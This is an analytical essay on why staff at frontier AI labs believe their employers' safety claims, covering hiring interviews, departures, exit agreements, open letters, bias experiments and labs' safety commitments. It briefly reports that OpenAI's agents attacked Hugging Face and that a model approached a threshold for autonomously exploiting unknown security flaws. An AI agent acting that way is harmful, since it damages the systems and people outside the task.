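Every candidate for a job at Anthropic has a culture interview with an employee. One applicant told Axios' *Scoop* they were asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety trade-offs that could reduce revenue. A former employee said the company suggests questions but doesn't fully script them, which could explain the difference. Two former employees said the stock question didn't use to be part of the process. Posts on Blind, an anonymous forum for workers, suggest that candidates were getting it in 2025. Daniela Amodei,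 Anthropic's president, has said the company had a culture interview from "day one", so the interview is probably older than the stock question.

None of these sources is ideal. The applicant wanted to stay anonymous to protect future job prospects, and nobody can check who writes on Blind. One poster there said they told the interviewer they would not be happy with worthless stock, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer.

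The question is a weak filter because candidates who prepare carefully can learn to sound relaxed about losing money. Axios cites a Bloomberg report that some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching. The founder of one company that sells it said the expense made sense because coaching could add $200,000 to a salary. But the question also has a merit that its critics may miss. Because it asks whether the candidate could accept Anthropic stopping, honest answers select people who would tolerate a shutdown, and not just people who want Anthropic to win.

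Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, comes closer to selecting for people who believe the leadership claim. It lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" among seven principles for staff and calls the mission "the final arbiter in our decisions", so people who think the race to the top is an excuse for racing would probably not apply.

Much of the selection happens before anyone applies. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a profile of Jacob Coxon, describes how he read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* at school and competed for Britain at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the six members of his team later worked for AI laboratories. In London he lived at Newspeak House, a shared residence where young people met to discuss technology and politics. One guest at its parties now leads Anthropic's testing of models for national-security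 threats, and another visitor is now Amodei's chief of staff. These connections suggest that some of the staff knew the ideas, and each other, long before Anthropic hired them, though a profile writer naturally picks out such coincidences. Their fears are therefore less likely to have come from the firm, and those who leave may lose friends as well as a job.

Departures can strengthen a consensus even if nobody changes their mind. In a hypothetical firm of 1,000 people, 600 believe the leadership claim. Each year 5 per cent of the believers and 20 per cent of the doubters leave, and 60 per cent of the replacements are believers. After one year the firm has 636 believers, and after five years about 736. A newcomer would see nearly three-quarters of the staff agreeing and might take this as evidence for the claim, although the share rose only because doubters left at a higher rate.

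Doubters may also leave one firm for another. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2026). By July 2026 he was a senior figure at Anthropic. His move removed a critic from OpenAI and gave Anthropic someone with first-hand reasons to prefer it to a rival.

### What leaders tell the staff

Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time making sure that Anthropic's culture is good. Every two weeks he speaks to the company for an hour from a three- or four-page document, covering products, geopolitics and the AI industry. Staff call the talk a "Dario Vision Quest". He also answers questions and posts his thoughts on the company's internal Slack. His aim is that "everyone has faith that everyone else there is working for the right reason" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026,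 *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time*).

Amodei was describing his own management in public, where potential recruits could hear him, so his account is good evidence of what he tries to do and weaker evidence that it works. He says he avoids "corpo speak" and acknowledges problems, and this candour could help staff find mistakes in his reasoning. But he also spends a regular hour presenting his own view of China, rivals and risk to a large part of the company. Quiroz-Gutierrez compares the approach to the "radical transparency" of the investor Ray Dalio, whose critics say this can make employees more guarded. If staff assume their colleagues have good motives, it also becomes awkward to ask whether anyone's shares are affecting their judgement.

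Amodei may need the talks more as the company grows. Anthropic had about 2,500 employees in February, and a count on LinkedIn found 5,567 in July. The two figures may not cover the same groups of people, but if they are roughly right, more than half the staff in July had been there less than six months. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that he has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

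The journalist Manthorpe spent many hours at Anthropic's events and with its technical staff, whose openness was useful to him. In *Notes on Anthropic*, he concluded that the talk of doom was sincere and that the company was "ideological" rather than "ethical", with firm beliefs about risk, the state and geopolitics. After one interview, a researcher mentioned a former professor who thought AI would greatly improve the advice people get. Manthorpe said the researcher should have told him that on the record. "That's not the Anthropic way," the researcher replied. This is a small example of socialisation, since the researcher had learned which true things to leave out. It is odd for a company to teach its staff to leave out good news, and this counts against the idea that they only repeat what flatters the product.

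Coxon heard stronger language at Anthropic. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he told WIRED that "endgame" and "crunch time" were literal quotes from his colleagues, who thought that Anthropic and its competitors would decide the fate of humanity in the next year or two. People who believe this have a strong reason to stay, because leaving now would mean missing the years they consider decisive.

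### OpenAI's Charter, shares and exit agreements

OpenAI used to include commitment to its mission in the criteria for its pay levels. Karen Hao, a journalist who spent three days in its office for a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, found that staff at one level had to understand and internalise the company's Charter. Staff at a higher level had to make sure their team's projects were consistent with it, and those at a level above that had to hold colleagues to it. Hao also interviewed nearly three dozen people, many of whom stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation or lacked permission to speak. She described a company preoccupied with secrecy, its image and the loyalty of its employees.

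In *Empire of AI* (2025), based partly on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI staff and executives, Karen Hao argues that the mission attracts talent and money and is vague enough for the leaders to keep reinterpreting it. Hao is a declared critic with a book to sell, and people who left unhappy are probably more willing to talk to her. The evidence about OpenAI's pay rules is harder to dismiss because it came from the company's own documents.

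Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build OpenAI's coding agent Codex, gave a friendlier account in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025). He had left after about a year without a grievance, and he probably held shares. He described the company as ambitious and secretive. He couldn't tell outsiders in detail what he was doing, but small teams started projects without waiting for a master plan. He thought everyone he met was trying to do the right thing. More of the safety work he saw dealt with practical harms such as abuse, self-harm and biological weapons than with an intelligence explosion. He and Hao agree about the secrecy, but he saw more freedom inside the company.

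OpenAI's leaders have appealed to both mission and money. WIRED reported that when Meta was offering very large pay packages in 2025, Altman told his researchers that "missionaries will beat mercenaries" and, in the same message, that OpenAI's stock had much more upside than Meta's.

The two were already hard to separate in November 2023. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on the 17th, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him, and the company soon announced his return. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt.

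In the letter, OpenAI's staff complained that the directors had said destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". That statement raised nearly the same question Anthropic later put to applicants, and by signing, more than nine in ten of OpenAI's employees gave the answer Anthropic's interviewer apparently disliked. The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic's candidates have to imagine a decision made for safety, while OpenAI's board had given its staff hardly any reason. Many signatories may have thought the board was wrecking a worthwhile project through incompetence.

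Social pressure was probably a factor too. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said on a podcast in 2024 that staff had heard the company would collapse if he didn't return, and that people were afraid to go against him, though she was defending her own decision. It would help to know whether recent hires with no shares to sell signed as often as everyone else, but nearly everyone signed, so there is little variation to study.

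In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused could lose their vested shares, which they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting, refused to sign and said he expected to give up equity worth about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the provision, though Vox then published company documents that included it and had his signature on them. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and it released former staff from the promise.

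Because of these agreements, we can't take the silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024 as evidence that they believed in its mission. Some of them stood to lose a lot of money by speaking out. Anthropic had a similar but smaller problem. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said in July 2024 that some of the company's severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms, and that it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

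### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

There is much less testimony from the other three firms, so we can't assume that they work in the same way. At Google DeepMind, the best evidence concerns military work. According to TIME, about 200 employees, roughly 5 per cent of the unit, signed a letter in 2024 asking it to end its contracts with military organisations. TIME also reported that when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders obtained a commitment from Google not to use their technology for military purposes. The signatories were trying to hold Google to that commitment. DeepMind's staff receive shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, which earns most of its revenue from advertising and other established businesses, so their wealth depends less on one laboratory staying at the frontier than it would at a firm that only develops AI.

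For Meta, one of the few detailed accounts is an essay that the researcher Tijmen Blankevoort circulated inside the company as he left in 2025. According to The Information, he complained that most people in Meta's AI group did not know what their mission was. This is only one man's view of a troubled period, when Zuckerberg was hiring a new team. If he was right, though, a company can keep building large models without much shared belief, as long as it pays well.

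The evidence from xAI is even weaker. Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer, said in 2025 that he resigned after the company told him he would lose his job unless he deleted a post ranking its unreleased Grok 3 below some rivals' models at coding. This is his side of the dispute, and it concerns loyalty to a product more than loyalty to a mission.

### Coxon's resignation and the replies

Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which fits French-Owen's impression that most safety work there was about practical harms. He said that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first", and that they believed nobody else would act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk".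 He called this a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack".

This is the clearest first-hand evidence that staff at Anthropic both fear AI and believe the leadership claim, but Coxon had worked there for only four months, which weakens it. He also told reporters things that helped his former employer. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, according to *Scoop* (2026), an Axios report about his equity. He called it "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, according to *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026). He worried that pressure to race would eventually lead a firm to cut corners, and he thought that "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead.

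He had little to gain financially. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he lost them. He also still owned a stake in OpenAI, and his warning could only have hurt its value. He did gain an audience, with more than 115 million views for his post. Some AI enthusiasts see his exit as part of a coordinated plan to win regulation that favours the biggest companies. He says he decided to leave on his own and only then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. People at non-profits that warn about AI did spread his message quickly, but that doesn't show who thought of it.

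Two colleagues who stayed agreed with much of what Coxon wrote. Hubinger confirmed that staff really believe AI could kill everyone. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns*). He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Both men had careers at Anthropic to protect, and the company was preparing to go public, so they are unlikely to have made these admissions to please investors. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

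According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon and Hubinger both think the risk is real and know the counterfactual argument, but Coxon no longer considers that argument a good enough reason to carry on, while Hubinger does. The claim about Hubinger is a guess, since he didn't explain in his reply why he stays. But the exchange does show that an Anthropic employee can say publicly that the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence. OpenAI's old exit agreements would have barred departing employees from saying something like that about OpenAI.

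Coxon's career also shows that someone can work at the frontier for years without relying on the leadership claim. He had known about the danger since his schooldays. At OpenAI he noticed when members of the safety team left, Kokotajlo among them, and a friend urged him to stop doing pretraining because it might be dangerous for the world. He carried on because he assumed that governments would coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary. "It felt like the warm-up to actual crunchtime," he told his profiler. Many of his colleagues may also have been waiting for someone else to step in, and they could do that without any particular faith in their employer.

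Others have described how working at an AI firm affected their own judgement. Richard Ngo, a research scientist who left OpenAI in 2024, has said he noticed at first hand how working at a laboratory distorts people's thinking. Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic's safety staff in February 2026, wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and in the organisation. These accounts are valuable because hardly anyone is better placed to notice the change, although people who have just left also have a reason to believe their judgement has improved.

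### The letter on pacing

"Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter that Amodei signed, is the nearest thing to a survey of opinion across the firms. A first-day copy of the list, saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 were anonymous and 70 left a public comment. The total later passed 1,300. The signatories want the US government to help build the tools for pacing, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

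thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives a rough count by firm that compares names on the list with staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Firm | Share of staff who signed | Staff on LinkedIn (rounded) | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 1 in 10 | 5,600 | 546 |
| OpenAI | about 1 in 30 | 10,500 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | about 1 in 50 | 10,200 | 199 |

Many people at Meta signed, including its chief scientist, but thezvi noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing. The organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, so the 90 per cent or more at each firm who didn't sign may have disagreed, been too busy, or never been invited. Anthropic's rate may be higher because it hires worried people or makes them worried, or because employees feel safer signing something their chief executive has signed.

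The letter was hardly a revolt, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it and the signatories did not ask their own employers to do anything. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause". Still, almost a quarter of the first day's signatories withheld their names, so some of them probably saw a risk in signing even with their leaders' approval.

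The wording is deliberately loose. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns that superintelligence would probably destroy humanity, complained that "address emerging risks" could mean either stopping today's models from hacking companies or preventing future ones from replacing humanity. He wrote that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately. thezvi agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but thinks the ambiguity was worth accepting to get so many signatures. Because of it, we can't infer from the number of signatories how many people hold any particular fear.

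The signatories' comments show that they disagree with each other, as The Decoder pointed out. One OpenAI employee wrote that he was not in favour of stopping and looked forward to "a thousand beautiful futures". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another colleague, Geoff Penington, used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder to find. OpenAI employees evidently do argue about these things and can do so under their own names. But the letter they all signed presents slowing down as something for governments and rivals to arrange together. They were not debating whether their own firm should stop by itself, which is the question that most directly tests the leadership claim.

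### When staff hold leaders to their promises

A defender of these firms can argue that shared purpose is one of the few checks on their leaders. Skilled researchers are scarce, and those who joined for a mission will notice when the company departs from it. Leaders could more easily change the direction of a company whose staff cared only about pay. Even under its old pay scale, which looks like indoctrination, OpenAI expected senior staff to hold others in the company to the Charter.

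In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, through which the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. In 2024 OpenAI gave up its exit agreements within days of their exposure, largely because Kokotajlo refused to sign and others raised the matter publicly. A few weeks later, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for protection against retaliation, saying that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

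But the concessions staff win can be temporary. Google removed the ban on weapons from its principles in 2025. When Anthropic refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its models in 2026, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging limits on military AI. They accused the Department of War of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). The letter was a clever response to race dynamics, because staff can tell each other where they stand when their leaders won't. Even so, Google has its broad agreement with the department.

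Employees can also use the same power to remove a check on their firm. In November 2023 OpenAI's employees used it against the board, the only body that could dismiss the chief executive. Whether or not the directors deserved to win, staff loyalty made the company's formal safeguard unusable. An employee who plans to stay quiet until something goes badly wrong may also never get a useful chance to speak. Firms can keep the most sensitive work from junior people, giving a warning may end an employee's career, and the danger may never become obvious to outsiders at any single moment.

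### What would tell the explanations apart

Selection is the easiest of the four to test. A firm could ask applicants what they think of the leadership claim before the first interview, then compare the answers of those who join with the answers of those who are rejected or turn the firm down. Exit surveys would show whether doubters leave sooner. The stories of Coxon's school and social circle suggest that selection is strong at Anthropic, at least for belief in the danger.

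Researchers can detect socialisation only by following the same people over time. The best comparison would be between candidates who narrowly passed the interview and those who narrowly failed, since both groups should start with similar views. If only those who passed became surer that the world needs Anthropic, the workplace would be the likely cause. Marks's remark about seniority is not enough to establish socialisation. Senior staff may be more worried because the most worried people joined first, because they have spent longer among worried colleagues, or because they know more.

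The third explanation, that money keeps people quiet, can be tested because shares vest on fixed dates. If it is right, resignations and public criticism should rise soon after staff can keep or sell their stock. Axios notes that the researchers who resigned from Google over safety did so after years of work, and presumably after their stock had vested. Coxon did the opposite, but that is only one case. Even employees who plan to donate every share have a reason to want a high share price, because the charities would gain from it, and Anthropic matches donations of equity one for one, up to a quarter of an employee's grant.

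If staff debated openly whether their firm should lead frontier AI development, they would be able to say in advance what evidence would change their minds, and some would change their minds when it arrived. People who rejected the claim that their firm should lead would stay, win promotion and sometimes win the argument. Anthropic's stock-market listing gives outsiders a chance to look for some of these signs, because it should make more of its employees rich enough to leave, or to speak freely if they stay.

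## What experiments show about self-serving moral judgement

It is hard to tell whether people inside a company believe in its mission because the belief suits them or because they know more about it. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning people to sides at random and giving everyone the same evidence. If the two sides then draw different conclusions, the likely cause is the side they were on. Critics of AI firms can point to several findings from research on self-serving judgement, but some have held up much better than others.

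### Reading the same evidence from opposite sides

In the 1990s Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer gave pairs of people the roles of plaintiff and defendant in a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. The best-known version is *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). The plaintiff wanted $100,000. Both people read the same case papers and guessed how much a judge had awarded the plaintiff after reading them. Accurate guesses earned money or points towards a course grade. In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff report that the plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice the defendants'. Pairs whose guesses were far apart were much more likely to end up in a costly dispute.

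*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. As in the original, people who learned their role before reading the case settled less often than people who learned it afterwards. But the effect was much smaller, and in a statistical comparison, the new results were more consistent with no effect than with the original finding. Hippel and Hoeppner still call their replication a success, because most of the results were in the same direction as in the original. The bias is probably real but weaker than the early papers suggest.

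This bias could distort premise 3, that the firm is better than its replacement. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, someone at Anthropic might have blamed carelessness, while someone at OpenAI might have seen an accident that could have happened to any leading laboratory. The bias could also make pacing harder to negotiate, because firms that all want a slowdown may still fail to agree if each thinks the fair limit is the one that disadvantages it least.

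Babcock and colleagues also found a simple remedy. They ran the lawsuit again with 98 business students and asked half the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining. The average gap between the two sides' guesses was about $4,700 in these pairs and $21,800 in the others. Only 4 per cent of the pairs who listed weaknesses failed to settle, compared with 35 per cent of the rest. In earlier experiments, telling people about the bias had made no difference. Participants expected it in their opponent but thought themselves immune. An AI executive who knows about motivated reasoning may therefore be no better protected from it than anyone else. Writing down the case against one's own firm might help more. Sutskever and Brockman did something like this in 2017, when they admitted that the prospect of equity had kept them from challenging Musk.

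### Working for a client

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether professionals can set their employer's interests aside, as they are supposed to. In the experiment, 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms each read five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those hired by the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those working for the investor. A difference this large would arise by chance about 4 times in 100 if the role had no effect.

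That is modest evidence, but the auditors had good reason to guard against bias. They had all come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was headed "Auditor independence and bias". The client was also imaginary, and a real client whose business they wanted to keep would probably have influenced them more.

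Moore and colleagues then ran two experiments, each with 112 paid volunteers, to find out what causes the bias. Some volunteers acted as agents for the buyer or seller of a company. After advising their side, they gave the experimenter a private valuation and earned a bonus if it was close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. In the first experiment, the sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure. Since the agents would have earned more by being accurate, they probably believed their valuations.

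Agents paid a flat fee, who gained nothing from a high or low price, were also biased, so an employee might lean towards the firm's view without owning shares. Moore and colleagues found no significant effect of pay scheme, but with only 56 agents across three schemes, they could easily have missed one. The experiment also doesn't rule out an effect from the much larger financial stakes at AI firms.

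Those agents first argued for a side and then had to judge impartially, which is close to what the head of an AI company does. Amodei makes the case for Anthropic to recruits, investors and governments, but must also judge whether its work has become too dangerous to continue. The conflict could affect his view of how careful Anthropic is and how much it speeds up the race (premises 3 and 5). Moore, Tetlock and colleagues called this process "moral seduction" in an earlier paper, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), and argued that professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

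### Feeling more moral than other people

Ben Tappin and Ryan McKay asked 270 people to rate themselves and the average person on 30 traits, some moral, such as honesty, and others related to sociability or competence. Rating oneself above average can be reasonable, as when someone knows that their IQ is 140 and the average is 100 (British Psychological Society, 2016). Tappin and McKay therefore tried to measure only the part of the difference that people had no good reason for. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* (2016), they report that virtually everyone irrationally inflated their own moral qualities, and by more than their other qualities. Young (2017) writes in *Belief in our moral superiority is the most irrational self-enhancing bias* that even prisoners consider themselves more moral than law-abiding people.

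The illusion would do the most damage to premise 3, which includes the claim that a firm is better motivated than its rivals. Altman and Musk thought they would be better custodians of AGI than Google, and Amodei's group thought it could do better than OpenAI. They may have been right, but they would probably have felt the same way if they had been wrong. The experiment doesn't match these cases exactly, because Tappin and McKay's participants compared themselves with a vague average person. A founder comparing his firm with a particular rival has some facts to go on, such as which of them published a risk report, and this should leave less room for self-flattery. The study also didn't examine what causes the feeling or what it leads people to do, as Medical Xpress' *Who is the fairest of them all?* (2016) points out.

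### Good deeds as a licence

Moral licensing is the idea that people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad afterwards. In the original 2001 experiment, people who had chosen a Black applicant for one job were more likely to recommend a white applicant for another. A critic might argue that Anthropic's safety research, or its founders' pledge to give away most of their wealth, makes them more comfortable about racing. That would distort their view of premise 5, because they would feel they had already made up for any harm they did by speeding up the field.

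Experiments give uncertain evidence for moral licensing, the tendency to behave worse after doing a good deed. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated an effect of 0.31 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person who had just done a good deed would behave worse than a randomly chosen person who had not about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. But published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that studies finding nothing often went unpublished. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) corrected for this using two methods, one of which gave an effect of 0.18 and the other roughly zero.

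Direct replications have found less support for moral licensing. In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) repeated a random selection of published studies online, with two and a half times as many participants. Of the 25 findings they checked, 73 per cent had originally shown licensing. In the replications, 8 per cent did, 72 per cent showed no significant effect, and 20 per cent showed the opposite, with good behaviour leading to more good behaviour.

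Moral licensing may still occur when other people are watching. In *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues combined 115 experiments and corrected for publication bias. They found an effect of about 0.5 when someone observed the participants and none when nobody did, which could explain why the online replications found so little. The pattern is somewhat plausible, because a good reputation is only useful with an audience, and AI firms have one. But the experiments with observers may also have differed from the others in other ways. On present evidence, critics of the AI firms would do better to leave moral licensing out of their case.

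### Persisting after bad news

The people at Anthropic who would have to conclude that AI can't be built safely, and stop, include those who decided to build it. *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) is the classic source for the worry that they would find this hard. Staw had 240 business students role-play an investment decision. He varied whether they were personally responsible for an earlier decision and whether that decision had turned out badly. Students who were responsible for a failure tended to put in more money, a pattern known as escalation of commitment. The same pattern could lead an AI firm's founders to keep believing premises 2 and 5, that who builds AI matters and that their entry did more good than harm, after the evidence had turned against those premises.

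Attempts to replicate this finding have also had mixed results. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021), Białek and colleagues tested 365 people and found no escalation. Participants instead invested more in the more promising projects. FORRT's replication database entry, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, also lists a 2022 study with mixed results. For the preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), researchers committed to a plan in advance and found partial support for Staw.

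Escalation is also hard to recognise from outside, because a company that spends more after a setback may be refusing to admit a mistake or may have good reasons to expect better results.

### From the laboratory to an AI firm

None of these experiments tested people who work at AI companies. Participants were mostly students and paid volunteers, and even the auditors judged invented cases. Most had little to lose, perhaps a few dollars or part of a grade, while leaders of AI firms have fortunes at stake and, by their own account, everyone's lives. Higher stakes might make people think harder, but they also give people a stronger reason to want a particular answer. AI executives have years to reconsider and colleagues who argue with them, which could correct some mistakes, but those colleagues work for the same firm and are likely to share their bias.

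The firms' critics also have interests of their own. Musk competes with the companies he criticises, and the Global Times speaks for a government that wants American chips. Investors in a rival gain if the public distrusts the leader, and charities that warn about AI would find it harder to raise money if the danger turned out to be small. In the lawsuit experiments, both plaintiffs and defendants tended to see bias only in their opponents, and a critic who uses this research against Anthropic risks doing the same.

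### Why a biased belief can still be true

Showing why someone holds a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. In Moore and colleagues' last experiment, every agent worked for a buyer or a seller, and this changed what they believed about the company. Even so, 25 per cent of them gave a private valuation within $1.5 million of the experts' figure. Similarly, Anthropic could be as careful as Amodei thinks it is, even if he thinks so for self-serving reasons.

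The research does justify giving less weight to a firm's opinion of itself. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one of three leading firms is the most careful, and that we have no idea which. The most careful firm has a 95 per cent chance of claiming to be so, and each of the others has a 90 per cent chance, because they flatter themselves. Hearing a firm make the claim then raises the chance that it is true from 33 per cent to only 35. Now suppose an outside assessor would approve the most careful firm 80 per cent of the time and each of the others 20 per cent. The assessor's approval would raise the chance to 67 per cent. Ignoring the firm's claim leaves the chance at 33 per cent, so the bias is no reason to conclude that the firm is careless.

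An outside check is much less useful if the assessor favours the firm, and the experiment with auditors suggests that this can easily happen. Those auditors were outsiders too, and merely imagining that a company had hired them made them more lenient. METR reviewed Anthropic at Anthropic's invitation, and embedded evaluators depend on a developer for their access. These assessors are probably still much better judges than the firm's own staff, but they would be more reliable if someone other than the developer chose them, paid them and guaranteed their access.

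Disclosing conflicts of interest is not enough on its own. In a dissertation on the subject, Cain found that disclosure has many shortcomings. AI firms also cannot be neutral about the rules for checking them. Loewenstein and his colleagues found that doctors and financial planners showed motivated bias about conflict-of-interest rules for their own fields, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Loewenstein thought professionals should help draft such rules, but noted that the medical and financial industries had generally made their own.

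## The firms' record when their commitments were tested

A safety decision shows unusual care only if an ordinary profit-seeking company in the same position would have decided differently. This is hard to establish, because a precaution can also prevent a lawsuit, please a regulator or win customers. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. thezvi agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decision in ways that aren't obvious. The most useful cases for judging premise 3 are therefore those where a firm made a specific promise before it came under pressure.

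### OpenAI's promises about computing power and control

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by that date, spread over four years. This was less generous than it sounded, because the amount was fixed while OpenAI's total kept growing. If the total doubled every year, the same amount would be 2.5 per cent of it after three years.

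The team didn't get even that, according to a May 2024 Fortune report. About half a dozen unnamed sources told Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. When Leike resigned that month, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team, ten months after announcing it, and said it would spread the work across its other research groups. Demand for ChatGPT had made chips scarce, so the most likely explanation is that OpenAI put customers and new models first. OpenAI had never published a schedule for handing over the chips, so outsiders couldn't tell in any given month whether it was breaking its promise.

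The promise of non-profit control lasted longer. By 2024 investors were making their funding conditional on a new structure. SoftBank could halve a planned $40 billion investment if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. OpenAI at first proposed that the non-profit give up control, but dropped this plan in May 2025 after former staff objected and it held talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of a public benefit corporation and owns about 26 per cent of it, while Microsoft owns about 27 per cent.

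OpenAI's non-profit kept formal control of the company and received a stake worth more than $100 billion. But nearly the same people sit on the boards of both, and the cap on investors' returns is gone. The cap was designed for the case where OpenAI builds AGI and earns what its founders thought AGI might earn. Losing it would cost the non-profit an enormous amount in that case, but little if OpenAI becomes an ordinary successful company.

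Musk's lawsuit did not settle whether OpenAI was entitled to do this. He wanted the court to unwind the for-profit structure and redirect $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust. After three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict was advisory, but the judge agreed with it and dismissed his claims as untimely. Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. A trial lawyer quoted in Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* said the case left open how far a non-profit may restructure after making commitments to donors and the public. Musk has vowed to appeal, but the judge suggested he would find that difficult because whether he sued in time is a question of fact and the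 jury had plenty of evidence for its answer.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets rules for models with dangerous abilities. Its highest level in cybersecurity is Critical, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems with no human involved. The framework then calls for halting further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

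On 7 August 2026, a few weeks after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI decided that its unreleased Astra model might be at that level. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the training stage in which a model's attempts are scored. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. Smaller runs continued, as did the Astra work that already met the new security requirements. In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI stressed that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

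So OpenAI slowed down but did not halt. It could defend this under its own rules, because it did not formally designate Astra as Critical until 1 September, and by then it had specified new safeguards. A stricter reader could reply that a firm that decides when a threshold has been crossed can always wait to declare it until the safeguards are ready.

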